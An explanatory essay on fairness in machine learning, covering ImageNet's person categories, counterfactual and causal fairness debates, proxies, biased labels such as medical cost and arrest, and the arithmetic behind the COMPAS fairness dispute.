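ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images, did much to start the current era of AI. Its makers took their categories from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English from the last century, and looked for pictures of each noun. This produced 2,832 categories of people. Yang, Qinami and colleagues, a group that included some of ImageNet's creators, re-examined these categories in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019).

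Twelve graduate students first marked each category as safe or unsafe. "Unsafe" covered slurs and words that could offend when applied to a stranger, such as "orphan" or "Zen Buddhist". Online workers then rated how easily each remaining category called up a mental picture, from 1 to 5, and the researchers recommended training only on categories that averaged at least 4.

| Categories of people | Number | Images |
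|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |
| Total | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

ImageNet came to include pictures for categories that can't be seen in a picture, such as "philanthropist", because of how its images were collected and labelled. Search engines supplied the candidate images, and they favour the most distinctive ones, so a search for "Bahamian" returns people in traditional costume. ImageNet then gave workers a word, a definition and a set of images, and told them to click on every image that contained what the word described. Workers given this kind of task tend to accept the images they are shown. The "Bahamian" category therefore ended up with people in traditional costume, and a model trained on it could learn that this is what Bahamians look like.

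Testing a model's accuracy does not screen out such categories. In a test by Yang and colleagues, a model recognised "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, with 89% accuracy because many of the pictures showed artefacts. In the ratings, "daughter" scored a perfect 5, although nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman.

According to ImageNet's website, the team disabled downloads of the full collection in January 2019, during this work. ImageNet later reported removing 2,702 of the categories of people, which would leave 130. The removal did not affect the 1,000 categories that most researchers use, only three of which are kinds of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player).

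Yang and colleagues also needed to know the demographics of the people pictured in the categories they wanted to keep. They labelled only colour, gender and age because they judged that the other attributes named in US discrimination law, such as religion, disability and national origin, couldn't be seen in a photograph. They asked workers to tick "male", "female" or "unsure", one of three skin tones and one of four age bands. "Unsure" was meant both for unclear pictures and for people whose gender expression is neither clearly male nor clearly female, so the data don't distinguish these two cases.

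Yang and colleagues tested workers on images the researchers had labelled themselves. A worker's score on an image was the number of labels that both the worker and the researchers chose, divided by the number that either chose. If the researchers had labelled a picture of two people dark, light, female, adult and child, a worker who ticked all of these except "child" scored 4/5. The researchers threw out all answers from workers who averaged below 0.5. This rule removes careless workers, but also anyone who sees race or gender very differently from the researchers, so part of the agreement in the final data comes from the rule. The researchers decided not to publish the labels for individual pictures, and planned a tool that would let users rebalance a category without seeing those labels.

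### Changing one thing about a person

Once a dataset has a column for race or gender, many fairness tests are based on what would have happened if the value in that column had been different. The US Supreme Court applied a version of this idea in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). It used the "but-for" test, which involves changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this idea into a formal fairness criterion. Let *A* be the protected attribute, *X* the other recorded facts, *U* the background factors that nobody recorded, and *Ŷ* the prediction. A prediction is counterfactually fair if, for a person with *X* = *x* and *A* = *a*,

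P(*Ŷ*[*A* ← *a*](*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*[*A* ← *a*′](*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

for every possible prediction *y* and every other value *a*′ of the attribute. The square brackets mean that we set the attribute to that value and let everything it causes change too. Both sides start from the same real person, and the prediction must have the same chances in the real world and in the imagined one.

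Checking this requires a causal model, a set of equations describing how each fact arises from others. The calculation first estimates the person's background factors from the recorded facts, then replaces the attribute, and finally works out what the other facts and the prediction would have been.

Kusner and colleagues describe an insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *U* is a driver's aggression, *A* is 1 for members of that race and 0 for others, and the preference for red cars is *X* = *U* + *A*. A driver of that race with *X* = 3 has *U* = 2. If we set *A* to 0 and leave *U* unchanged, *X* falls to 2. An insurer that charges £100 for each point of *X* would charge this driver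 £300 in the real world and £200 in the imagined one, so its price is unfair. An insurer that charges £100 × (*X* − *A*) would charge £200 in both.

The insurer in this example has to use race to be fair. If it leaves out this protected attribute, an approach computer scientists call fairness through unawareness, it can't tell whether a driver's preference for red cars comes from aggression or something else.

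Whether a prediction is counterfactually fair depends entirely on the causal model, which Kusner and colleagues call a strong assumption. If people of one race really did drive more aggressively because of something their race had caused, the criterion would forbid a car insurer from charging more for that aggression. Kusner and colleagues also take the list of protected attributes as given, and treat each attribute as something that can change while the background factors stay the same.

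### Whether race or sex can change alone

Some sociologists and philosophers reject this last assumption. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, relays the objection to a line in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's textbook *Causality* about whether an employer would have acted the same way had the employee's race been different and everything else the same. The objection is that this reduces race to something like skin colour.

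*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) gives the argument in full, using graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In the 1970s the university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap disappeared within individual departments, because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. Two invented departments can reproduce these figures. Suppose mathematics admits 50% of its applicants and history 20%, regardless of sex. If 80% of men and 50% of women apply to mathematics and the rest apply to history, the university admits 44% of the men and 35% of the women.

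In Pearl's approach, one arrow runs from sex to admission and another path runs from sex through choice of department. The first is the "direct effect", which he treats as the discrimination. Measuring it means letting applicants choose their departments as they really do, then changing only the sex on each form. In the invented case this doesn't change admissions, so the direct effect is zero and the whole nine-point gap runs through choice of department. The same admissions would still fail strict counterfactual fairness, because changing an applicant's sex from the start would also change the chance of applying to mathematics.

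Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to something both methods take for granted. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A causal model of this kind is modular, meaning that we can change one arrow and leave the others, and the meaning of every box, as they were.
2. Some facts about a social group are part of what the group is, and so are not effects of belonging to it.
3. Changing facts of that kind changes the group itself.
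4. Which subjects people think suit women is a fact of that kind about sex.
5. So no separate thing called "sex" is left over whose effect we could measure while holding choice of department fixed.

They support the second and third premises with the example of religion. Suppose a diagram showed being Catholic as the cause of attending Sunday Mass and believing in the resurrection. Modularity would imply that we could send every Catholic to synagogue on Saturdays instead without changing what "Catholic" means. That seems absurd, because Mass is part of what makes Catholicism what it is. This claim is about the religion rather than each member, since an individual Catholic can skip Mass.

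For the fourth premise, they ask why people worry about sex discrimination in particular. Rejecting applicants with attached earlobes would be irrational and unkind, but it would be one admissions officer's quirk. Rejecting women is a different kind of wrong because sex already affects what people expect of each other and which careers they encourage. In their phrase, "math is a male-y thing", and laws against discrimination exist to solve this problem. A test based on an imagined world in which as many women as men apply to mathematics removes the pattern that makes the treatment of women a matter of concern.

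The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which is also the least secure. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that a full defence of it is outside the scope of their paper, and they offer no test for telling a part of a group's social meaning from an effect of it. A lender with columns for income, neighbourhood and savings could not use the argument to work out which of them are part of race. The earlobe example shows that sex must have some social meaning for discrimination by sex to be a special wrong, but not that choice of department is part of that meaning.

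The argument is also stronger against some questions than others. To ask what admissions would look like if women everywhere chose mathematics as often as men, we have to imagine a society in which being a woman means something else. Changing the name on one application to one mathematics department leaves society as it is, and the committee will read the new name with its usual associations. In a later paper, *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that each test of discrimination relies on a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment, and that researchers seldom state either. They do not think such tests are impossible or misguided.

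### Changing the signal, or finding a match

*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) defends experiments of the second kind. In a well-known 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers otherwise similar résumés under names that sounded black or white, and the names affected how many employers called back. The experimenters changed only a signal of race. They used birth records and a survey to choose names that employers would read as black or white, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are more common among black Americans but did not sound black to people in the survey.

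Weinberger argues that the experiment still measures an effect of race, not of names, because the name matters only for what the employer infers from it. He compares it to testing whether authenticity raises the price of a painting. A researcher can't turn a forgery into an original, but can change its description in the catalogue. That test works even though the value of authenticity is a social convention.

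Weinberger also responds to an example from Kohler-Hausmann's *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. In an imagined society, Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement for them. Kohler-Hausmann points out that an anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes on walking would miss the hierarchy. Weinberger agrees but says that putting a cape on a commoner is still a good way to test whether people treat Royals differently on pavements.

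The method needs a short list of signals, as Weinberger admits. After the 2016 US presidential debates, academics restaged one with the sexes reversed, and many in the audience disliked the male "Clinton" more than the original. But people read a smile differently on a man, so this result does not show that Hillary Clinton escaped prejudice. A fair comparison would have to change the smile too, then the gestures and the jokes, until nothing of the original candidate was left. The method also can't separate race from class, since a name may signal both.

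An auditor can see every column a prediction model receives, so the list of signals is finite. But the auditor must still decide which columns to change. Changing the name but not the postcode or school treats the latter two as facts about the applicant that are unrelated to race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to defend that assumption.

Matching compares different people instead of imagining one person changed. In *Reconciling Algorithmic Fairness Criteria* (2023), the philosopher Fabian Beigang proposes applying group criteria to matched people, who differ in group but are alike in the other respects that matter. Pairing 100 men and 100 women from the invented Berkeley by department gives 50 pairs in mathematics and 20 in history. The university admits 41% of both the men and the women in these pairs. The pairs leave out 30 men who applied to mathematics and 30 women who applied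 to history. Matching shows that the departments treat similar applicants alike, but it discards the people who account for the gap. It therefore cannot reveal whether the university gives history too few places because it regards history as a subject for women.

### What counts as a proxy

Many organisations try to avoid these problems by deleting the race or gender column. The red car example shows one reason this fails. Another is that the remaining columns often reveal the deleted value, as they do for sex in the Adult census data. Organisations could delete these proxies too, but people disagree about what counts as a proxy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four accounts and tests them on two main cases. In one, a lender's model uses postcodes in a segregated country. In the other, a model for hiring software engineers gives lower scores to graduates of certain women's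 colleges. The table applies each account to both cases.

| Account: a feature is a proxy if ... | Postcode in lending | Women's college in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| it correlates strongly with the attribute | Yes, if segregation is strong enough | Depends on the direction of the correlation |
| it predicts the outcome only because of that correlation | No, since it also reflects wealth | Yes, if the colleges teach computing as well as others |
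| past injustice explains the link | Yes | Arguably, since many date from when leading universities refused women |
| somebody uses it in order to select by the attribute | Only if the lender means to | No, if the model found the pattern unprompted |

Correlation is the easiest account to apply, but it requires a choice of direction and threshold. Suppose 20 of 400 female applicants attended one of the colleges. Everyone who attended is a woman, but 95% of the women did not attend. The US Supreme Court faced the same problem in a 1979 case about a hiring preference for veterans. Almost all veterans were men, but many men were not veterans, and the court declined to treat the preference as discrimination by sex. It also found no evidence that the legislature had adopted the preference to exclude women, which is the fourth account's test. A model has no such purpose, so that account can apply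 to the people who choose the model's features but not to a pattern the model learns by itself.

The second account, information value, best explains why proxies matter. If society forbids using sex even where sex predicts something, it makes little sense to allow a feature that predicts only by standing in for sex. An analyst can test for this by checking whether the feature still predicts the outcome among people of the same sex. The account's weakness is that it doesn't treat postcode as a proxy for race, because postcode also carries information about wealth, even though past discrimination helps to explain why wealth differs by race.

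The account based on injustice applies to postcode, but it may apply to too many other features. Past discrimination has also affected income, savings and schooling, and a lender that stopped using all of these would have little left to predict with. The account therefore works better as a reason to examine a feature closely than as a rule for deleting it.

A model can also use proxies in ways that don't show in its results. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* points out that one feature may count in a group's favour and another against it, so that the two cancel out and the selection rates look equal. The thesis proposes calculating how much each feature added to each person's score, then testing whether a second model can predict the person's group from those amounts. If it can, that is a good reason to investigate, though it may mean only that the groups differ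 in facts relevant to the decision. Both this check and the test for information value need the protected attribute that the organisation was proposing to delete.

### Whether to keep crude categories

There is a strong practical case for keeping race and gender in a dataset. Yang and colleagues note that most methods for making a model fairer need a record of the protected attribute. Nobody could have found the high error rates for darker-skinned women in commercial face software without first sorting faces by skin type and sex. Some critics want to replace racial categories because they think using them makes them seem natural. Khan and Fu report a reply from Alex Hanna and colleagues, who argue that researchers can't ignore these categories because people suffer for the race others believe them to be.

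How far the results can be trusted depends on how the categories are flawed. Random labeling mistakes usually make a real gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a system errs on 10% of one group and 30% of another, the groups are the same size, and annotators put a fifth of each in the wrong one. The recorded error rates are then 14% and 26%, so a 20-point gap appears as 12 points. Broad categories can hide a gap entirely. If a dataset's "Asian" category holds 900 Koreans with an error rate of 2% and 100 Filipinos with a rate of 20%, the category's overall rate is 3.8%. An auditor who compares only that figure with a 4% rate for white people will miss the higher rate for Filipinos.

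Labeling mistakes that follow stereotypes are worse than random ones. If annotators and face software both take short-haired women for men, the software's mistakes will match the labels and be scored as correct. A gap between groups that appears in crude data is therefore usually worth investigating, but finding no gap is much weaker evidence that none exists.

The best source for data on race depends on the harm being studied. For bias in police stops, the race an officer would see matters more than the one a driver would write on a form. For a benefit office worried about whether a community trusts it enough to apply, people's own answers are better, where the law allows the office to ask. For errors caused by under-exposed photographs, measured skin tone is much better than racial categories. A single "race" column will be wrong for at least one of these purposes, and nobody will be able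 to tell which unless the organisation records who filled in the column and what choices they had.

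## When the label measures the wrong thing

An accurate record of race or sex is of little use if the label poorly measures what the organisation wants to know. A patient's need for care, a defendant's risk of reoffending and a job applicant's merit can't be observed directly, so organisations infer them from something they can record. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) call such an unobservable quantity a construct and argue that many of the harms discussed in the fairness literature come from a mismatch between a construct and the data used to infer it.

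### Checking a measure

One of the two tests that Jacobs and Wallach borrow from the social sciences is reliability, which is whether measuring the same thing again gives a similar answer. One model in New York rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. It gave a respected teacher with 26 years' experience a score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though teaching ability is very unlikely to change that fast.

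A measure has construct validity if it measures what its users think it measures. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven kinds. The table applies them to a hospital that wants to help the patients with the greatest need and uses the cost of each patient's care to measure need.

| Kind of validity | Question | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Yes, since sicker patients generally cost more |
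| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No, since cost also depends on access to care |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | Partly, since cost rises with the number of illnesses |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other construct? | Yes, it picks up how easily people can get care |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that were not used to build it? | Less well if equally costly groups differ in health |
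| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers expect of the construct? | No, it implies that better access to care increases need |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Sicker patients can lose places to healthier ones |

Validity is a matter of degree, and a measure can do well on some aspects of it and badly on others. Agreement between two measures is weak evidence of validity if they share a flaw, as two risk scores based on arrests would. For a contested construct such as merit, an organisation must state which meaning it intends.

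### Cost as a label for medical need

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a real programme of this kind. American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. The researchers obtained one tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with their costs, diagnoses and test results. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

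The software did not use race. Its label was a patient's total medical spending in the coming year, which it predicted about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, spending averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

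The gap arose because Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers suggest other causes, including difficulties with transport, the demands of work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Whatever the cause, a model that predicted cost perfectly would still have underestimated Black patients' illness.

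The study's best-known figure is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation in which the researchers compared a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it, swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the threshold were equally ill. The simulation used each patient's race and actual health that year, which would not be available to a model making predictions in advance. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes the figure as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the simulation did not test that change.

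To test other labels, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on two-thirds of their data and applied them to the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
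| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share, to 26.7%, still far below 46.5%. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients, which matters if the programme aims to save money.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label combining health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. By contrast, doctors' discretion had corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band.

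Chronic conditions are an imperfect label too. They enter the records only after a diagnosis, so people who seldom see a doctor may look healthier than they are. The programme is also meant for the patients who would benefit most, who are not necessarily the sickest.

### Arrest as a label for crime

The hospital had health records to compare with its costs, but nobody has a complete record of crimes. The documentation for COMPAS, the courts' risk-scoring program, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Many offences never lead to an arrest, and police sometimes arrest innocent people.

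Critics often assume that arrest records exaggerate Black people's share of crime, and the evidence for this is strongest for drug offences. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although police arrest Black Americans for drug offences at more than twice the rate of white Americans.

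Violent crime shows a different pattern. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) analysed about 3.5 million violent incidents recorded by police in 16 states between 2007 and 2016. Arrests followed 56% of incidents with a White offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. Much of the gap came from where the incidents happened. Police made arrests in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis, where 89% of the offenders in these assaults were Black, and in 54% in Nashville, where 57% were Black. Within each city, arrest rates for Black and White offenders were similar.

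The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into some crimes with Black victims, or that people who distrust the police may cooperate less. Their data cover only incidents known to the police, so they can't show which way the bias runs for violent crime as a whole. Arrest rates also varied by offence, from roughly a quarter of rapes to about 70% of murders, so no single correction for race would fix arrest labels.

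These errors affect fairness tests as well as training. One common test, equalized odds, requires true positive and false positive rates to be equal across groups. Suppose a model scores 1,000 people in each of two groups and flags 400 in each as likely to reoffend. Police later arrest 400 people in each group. The arrests in group A include everyone who reoffended, but in group B another 100 people reoffended without being caught. The last two columns show the results for group B when those 100 people are counted as reoffenders, first if the model had flagged 20 of them and then if it had flagged 70.

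| | Group A, arrests and truth | Group B, arrests | Group B, truth if 20 flagged | Group B, truth if 70 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 400 | 400 | 500 | 500 |
| Reoffended and flagged | 280 | 280 | 300 | 350 |
| Did not reoffend | 600 | 600 | 500 | 500 |
| Did not reoffend but flagged | 120 | 120 | 100 | 50 |
| True positive rate | 70% | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% |

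The model exactly satisfies equalized odds when measured against arrests, but in both cases it violates the criterion when measured against actual reoffending, to group B's advantage. An auditor with only the arrest records would see the same figures in either case.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova applied similar reasoning to COMPAS. They asked what would follow if white defendants had really reoffended as often as Black defendants, meaning that 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being arrested. For most ways of dividing these hidden reoffenders between high and low scores, the gaps between the races would be even larger than in the arrest data.

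Researchers can measure the problem directly when they deliberately corrupt the labels, as Ceccon and colleagues did by flipping them. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports such an experiment with models that mark out regions of an image, using photographs of celebrities. When the level of corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the performance gap between groups grew from 5.5 to 17.0 percentage points on the clean labels, but appeared to shrink from 11.4 to 10.0 on the corrupted ones.

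### Two assumptions about the data

The computer scientists Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian distinguish the world as it is, the world as observed, and the decisions people make from their observations. A college that wants to admit determined applicants, for example, may observe only how applicants answer a questionnaire, and the answers can misrepresent their determination more for one group than for another.

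Anyone who has only the observed data must assume something about this distortion. Friedler and colleagues describe two common assumptions:

- "What you see is what you get" means that differences in the data reflect real differences between people.
- "We're all equal" means that the groups are essentially alike in the respects that matter, so a gap between them in the data comes from how someone measured them.

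Some people hold the second view as a moral position. They accept that groups may differ today but think decisions should ignore differences caused by circumstances people did not choose.

Arrest records alone can't show which factual assumption is right. If there are no false arrests, the recorded rate of reoffending is the true rate multiplied by the share of reoffenders whom police arrest. Suppose the recorded rates are 30% in one group and 20% in the other. If police arrest half of the reoffenders in both groups, the true rates are 60% and 40%. If the true rate is 60% in both, police arrest half of the reoffenders in the first group and a third in the second. Both situations produce the same records, and collecting more records would only make the recorded rates more precise. Choosing between the two explanations requires other evidence, such as surveys that ask people about their own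 offences.

A biased label affects which remedies will work. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes a simulated lending example in which the true outcome doesn't depend on the protected attribute and only the recorded label is biased. Deleting the attribute from the features removed the bias, because nothing else in the simulation was linked to it. Enforcing fairness criteria that relied on the biased label did not remove the bias.

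Both assumptions can be wrong at once. In the hospital study, cost was a distorted measure of need, and the groups also differed in health. Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions, compared with 1.2 for White patients. Black patients made up 12% of the patient records, so a hospital that assumed equal need and selected the same share of each group would have had a programme that was 12% Black, which is lower than the 17.7% the biased software produced.

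### Accurate data about an unjust world

*Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2023) distinguishes two ways past injustice can affect data. It can make the data inaccurate, or it can leave people with less wealth, worse health or fewer skills, which the data then record correctly. The second is historical bias, and better measurement helps only with the first.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm* reports an example from one of Hellman's talks. A woman has a low income because she is paid less for being a woman, and a bank then refuses her a loan because of that income. The bank's income figure is accurate and the bank did not set her pay, but its refusal carries the earlier wrong into another part of her life. Hellman calls this compounding injustice. In a 2021 version of the article, she argues that if an action would compound an injustice, that is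 a reason against it. Other reasons can outweigh this one, so the bank need not always approve the loan.

The principle is hard for a bank to apply because the bank can see that an applicant's income is low but seldom knows why. Suppose two applicants have the same income and the same chance of repaying, but one is poor because of discrimination and the other because of an accident. The principle gives the bank an extra reason to lend to the victim of discrimination, which many people would find unfair. The loan could also leave her worse off if she can't repay it.

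*Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) offers a rival account. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description, banks should care whether their algorithms keep disadvantage aligned with traits such as race, because that pattern causes harm. A bank could study how its lending affects whole groups without tracing each applicant's history. But this account gives no special weight to someone who is poor because of an isolated injustice. Both accounts give banks a reason to be concerned about racial gaps in American lending, but neither specifies how much profit or accuracy a bank should give up.

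### Asking the people in the data

*Representation Fidelity* (Elstner and Potthast, 2026) proposes checking an organisation's data about people against what those people write about themselves. Their example is a bank that asks how long applicants have been in their current job. The answer may predict repayment well for most people but put someone who has just changed jobs at an unjustified disadvantage. An auditor would compare the bank's data with the applicant's own account and count the relevant facts that the bank had missed or recorded in less detail.

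Elstner and Potthast had six language models write a total of 30,000 loan application letters for the 1,000 applicants in the German Credit dataset, which dates from the 1970s. Two annotators compared 47 of the letters with the original data and found an average of about 24 additions or extra details per letter. The models had invented many of these, so the number doesn't measure how much the bank failed to learn about the real applicants.

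The method is at an early stage. Elstner and Potthast set no threshold for an acceptable mismatch, and their best automatic measure correlated at only 0.48 with the annotators' overall counts. Real applicants would also have reason to describe themselves favourably.

The proposal checks the features a model uses, so it would not by itself reveal a bad label. The same idea could still help with labels, because a hospital that asked patients about their health would have evidence of need that did not depend on how much it had spent on them.

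## The formal fairness criteria and why they conflict

Most formal fairness criteria compare a model's results with recorded outcomes, so a bad label can make them meaningless. Even when the data are accurate, a model can meet one criterion and fail another, and two papers from 2016 and 2017 prove that this is usually unavoidable.

### Five criteria and the complaints behind them

Let *A* be a person's group and *Y* the outcome, which is 1 for people who have it and 0 for everyone else. Let *Ŷ* be 1 if the model flags the person, and let *S* be the risk score. P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *a*) is then the share of group *a* that the model flags. Four of the main criteria apply to any two groups *a* and *b*:

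- Demographic parity requires P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = *b*), so the model flags an equal share of each group. It answers people who complain that a benefit office investigates their community more than others.
- Equalized odds requires P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = *b*) for both *y* = 1 and *y* = 0. The true positive rates must match, and so must the false positive rates. The complaint here comes from honest claimants who face investigation more often than honest claimants in another group.
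- Predictive parity requires P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *A* = *a*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *A* = *b*), which means equal positive predictive values. If it fails, a flag is weaker evidence against one group, and officers investigate its members on thinner grounds.
- Calibration within groups requires P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *A* = *a*) = *s* for every score *s* in every group. Without it, a score of 0.3 could mean a 20% risk for women and a 40% risk for men.

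Demographic parity does not depend on whether the people selected are qualified. Procaccia and de Raaij imagine two groups of four people, each with two qualified members. A model that is right about everyone in the first group and wrong about everyone in the second selects two people from each, so it satisfies demographic parity. But it fails equalized odds as badly as a model can, with a true positive rate of 100% in the first group and 0% in the second.

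A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity, as Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Suppose a city flags everyone who scores above 0.5. If the flagged people in one group all score 0.9, those in the other all score 0.6, and the scores are calibrated, the positive predictive values are 90% and 60%.

All four criteria concern averages, so a model can satisfy them while treating two nearly identical people very differently. The individual fairness that Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012 addresses that complaint. It requires

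*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

for every two people *x* and *y*. Here *d* measures how different the two people are for the purpose of the task, *M* gives each person's chances of each decision, and *D* measures how different those chances are. If two claimants are 0.1 apart, the model may give one a 30% chance of investigation and the other 40%, but not 45%. A model that gives everybody the same chance always passes, so designers look for the most accurate model that meets the condition. The hard part is *d*. Somebody has to decide how alike a cleaner with irregular hours and a clerk with a fixed salary are, and Procaccia and de Raaij mention asking randomly chosen people as one way to settle it.

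Many other criteria are variants of these five. Equality of opportunity, for instance, keeps only the equalized odds requirement that true positive rates be equal across groups. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists 20 measures, 14 of which cover only one protected attribute at a time.

### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a risk-scoring program used by courts, based on records from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 and does not use their race. ProPublica counted a score above 4 as higher risk and checked which defendants were arrested again within two years.

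| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, but rated higher risk | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| New arrest, but rated lower risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |

The first row gives false positive rates, and the second gives false negative rates, which equal one minus the true positive rates. The differences in both rates disadvantaged Black defendants, and ProPublica concluded that the program was biased.

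Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that these were the wrong measures. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* (Raghavan, 2024) recounts that the company argued COMPAS had predictive parity and also "accuracy equity", meaning that it predicted about equally well for both races. In the company's own analysis, the program's AUC was about 0.7. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant with a new arrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

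Both sides were right about their own measure. Chouldechova tested all the measures on the records of 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. COMPAS was roughly calibrated, and it met predictive parity when the cut-off was 4 or higher. Its error rates differed between the two groups at every cut-off, including 7, which some of ProPublica's critics thought more suitable.

Unequal error rates can lead to unequal punishment. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk label adds a fixed amount to every penalty, then among people who do not reoffend, the groups' average penalties differ by that amount multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. At the rates ProPublica reported, a label that added 30 days in jail would mean about six more days, on average, for Black defendants with no new arrest than for white defendants with no new arrest.

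### Why the error rates could not match

The conflict follows from simple arithmetic. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The model correctly flags *N* × *p* × TPR of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, where PPV is the positive predictive value. With a PPV of 80%, for example, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the *N* × (1 − *p*) people who don't have the outcome gives the false positive rate:

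FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

This is the earlier formula for positive predictive value, rearranged. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, the last two factors are the same for both, so if their base rates differ, their false positive rates must differ too. The only exceptions are a model that never flags anyone wrongly and one that flags nobody who has the outcome.

In this example, two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 20%. The last column shows the results when the model flags more people in the second group so that the false positive rates match.

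| | First group | Second group | Second group, false positive rate raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 | 160 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged | 100 | 40 | 160 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% | 50% |

One way to match the false positive rates is to wrongly flag another 120 people in the second group, but then only half of the flags in that group would be correct. The designers could instead lower the first group's false positive rate to 5% and keep its PPV at 80%. The model would then flag only 100 of the 500 people in that group who have the outcome, a true positive rate of 20%.

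In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest, so the first factor in the formula is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If both groups had the same PPV and true positive rate, the false positive rate would be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, largely because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who went on to have a new arrest (72%, compared with 52% of the white ones). Putting ProPublica's error rates into the formula gives PPVs of about 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

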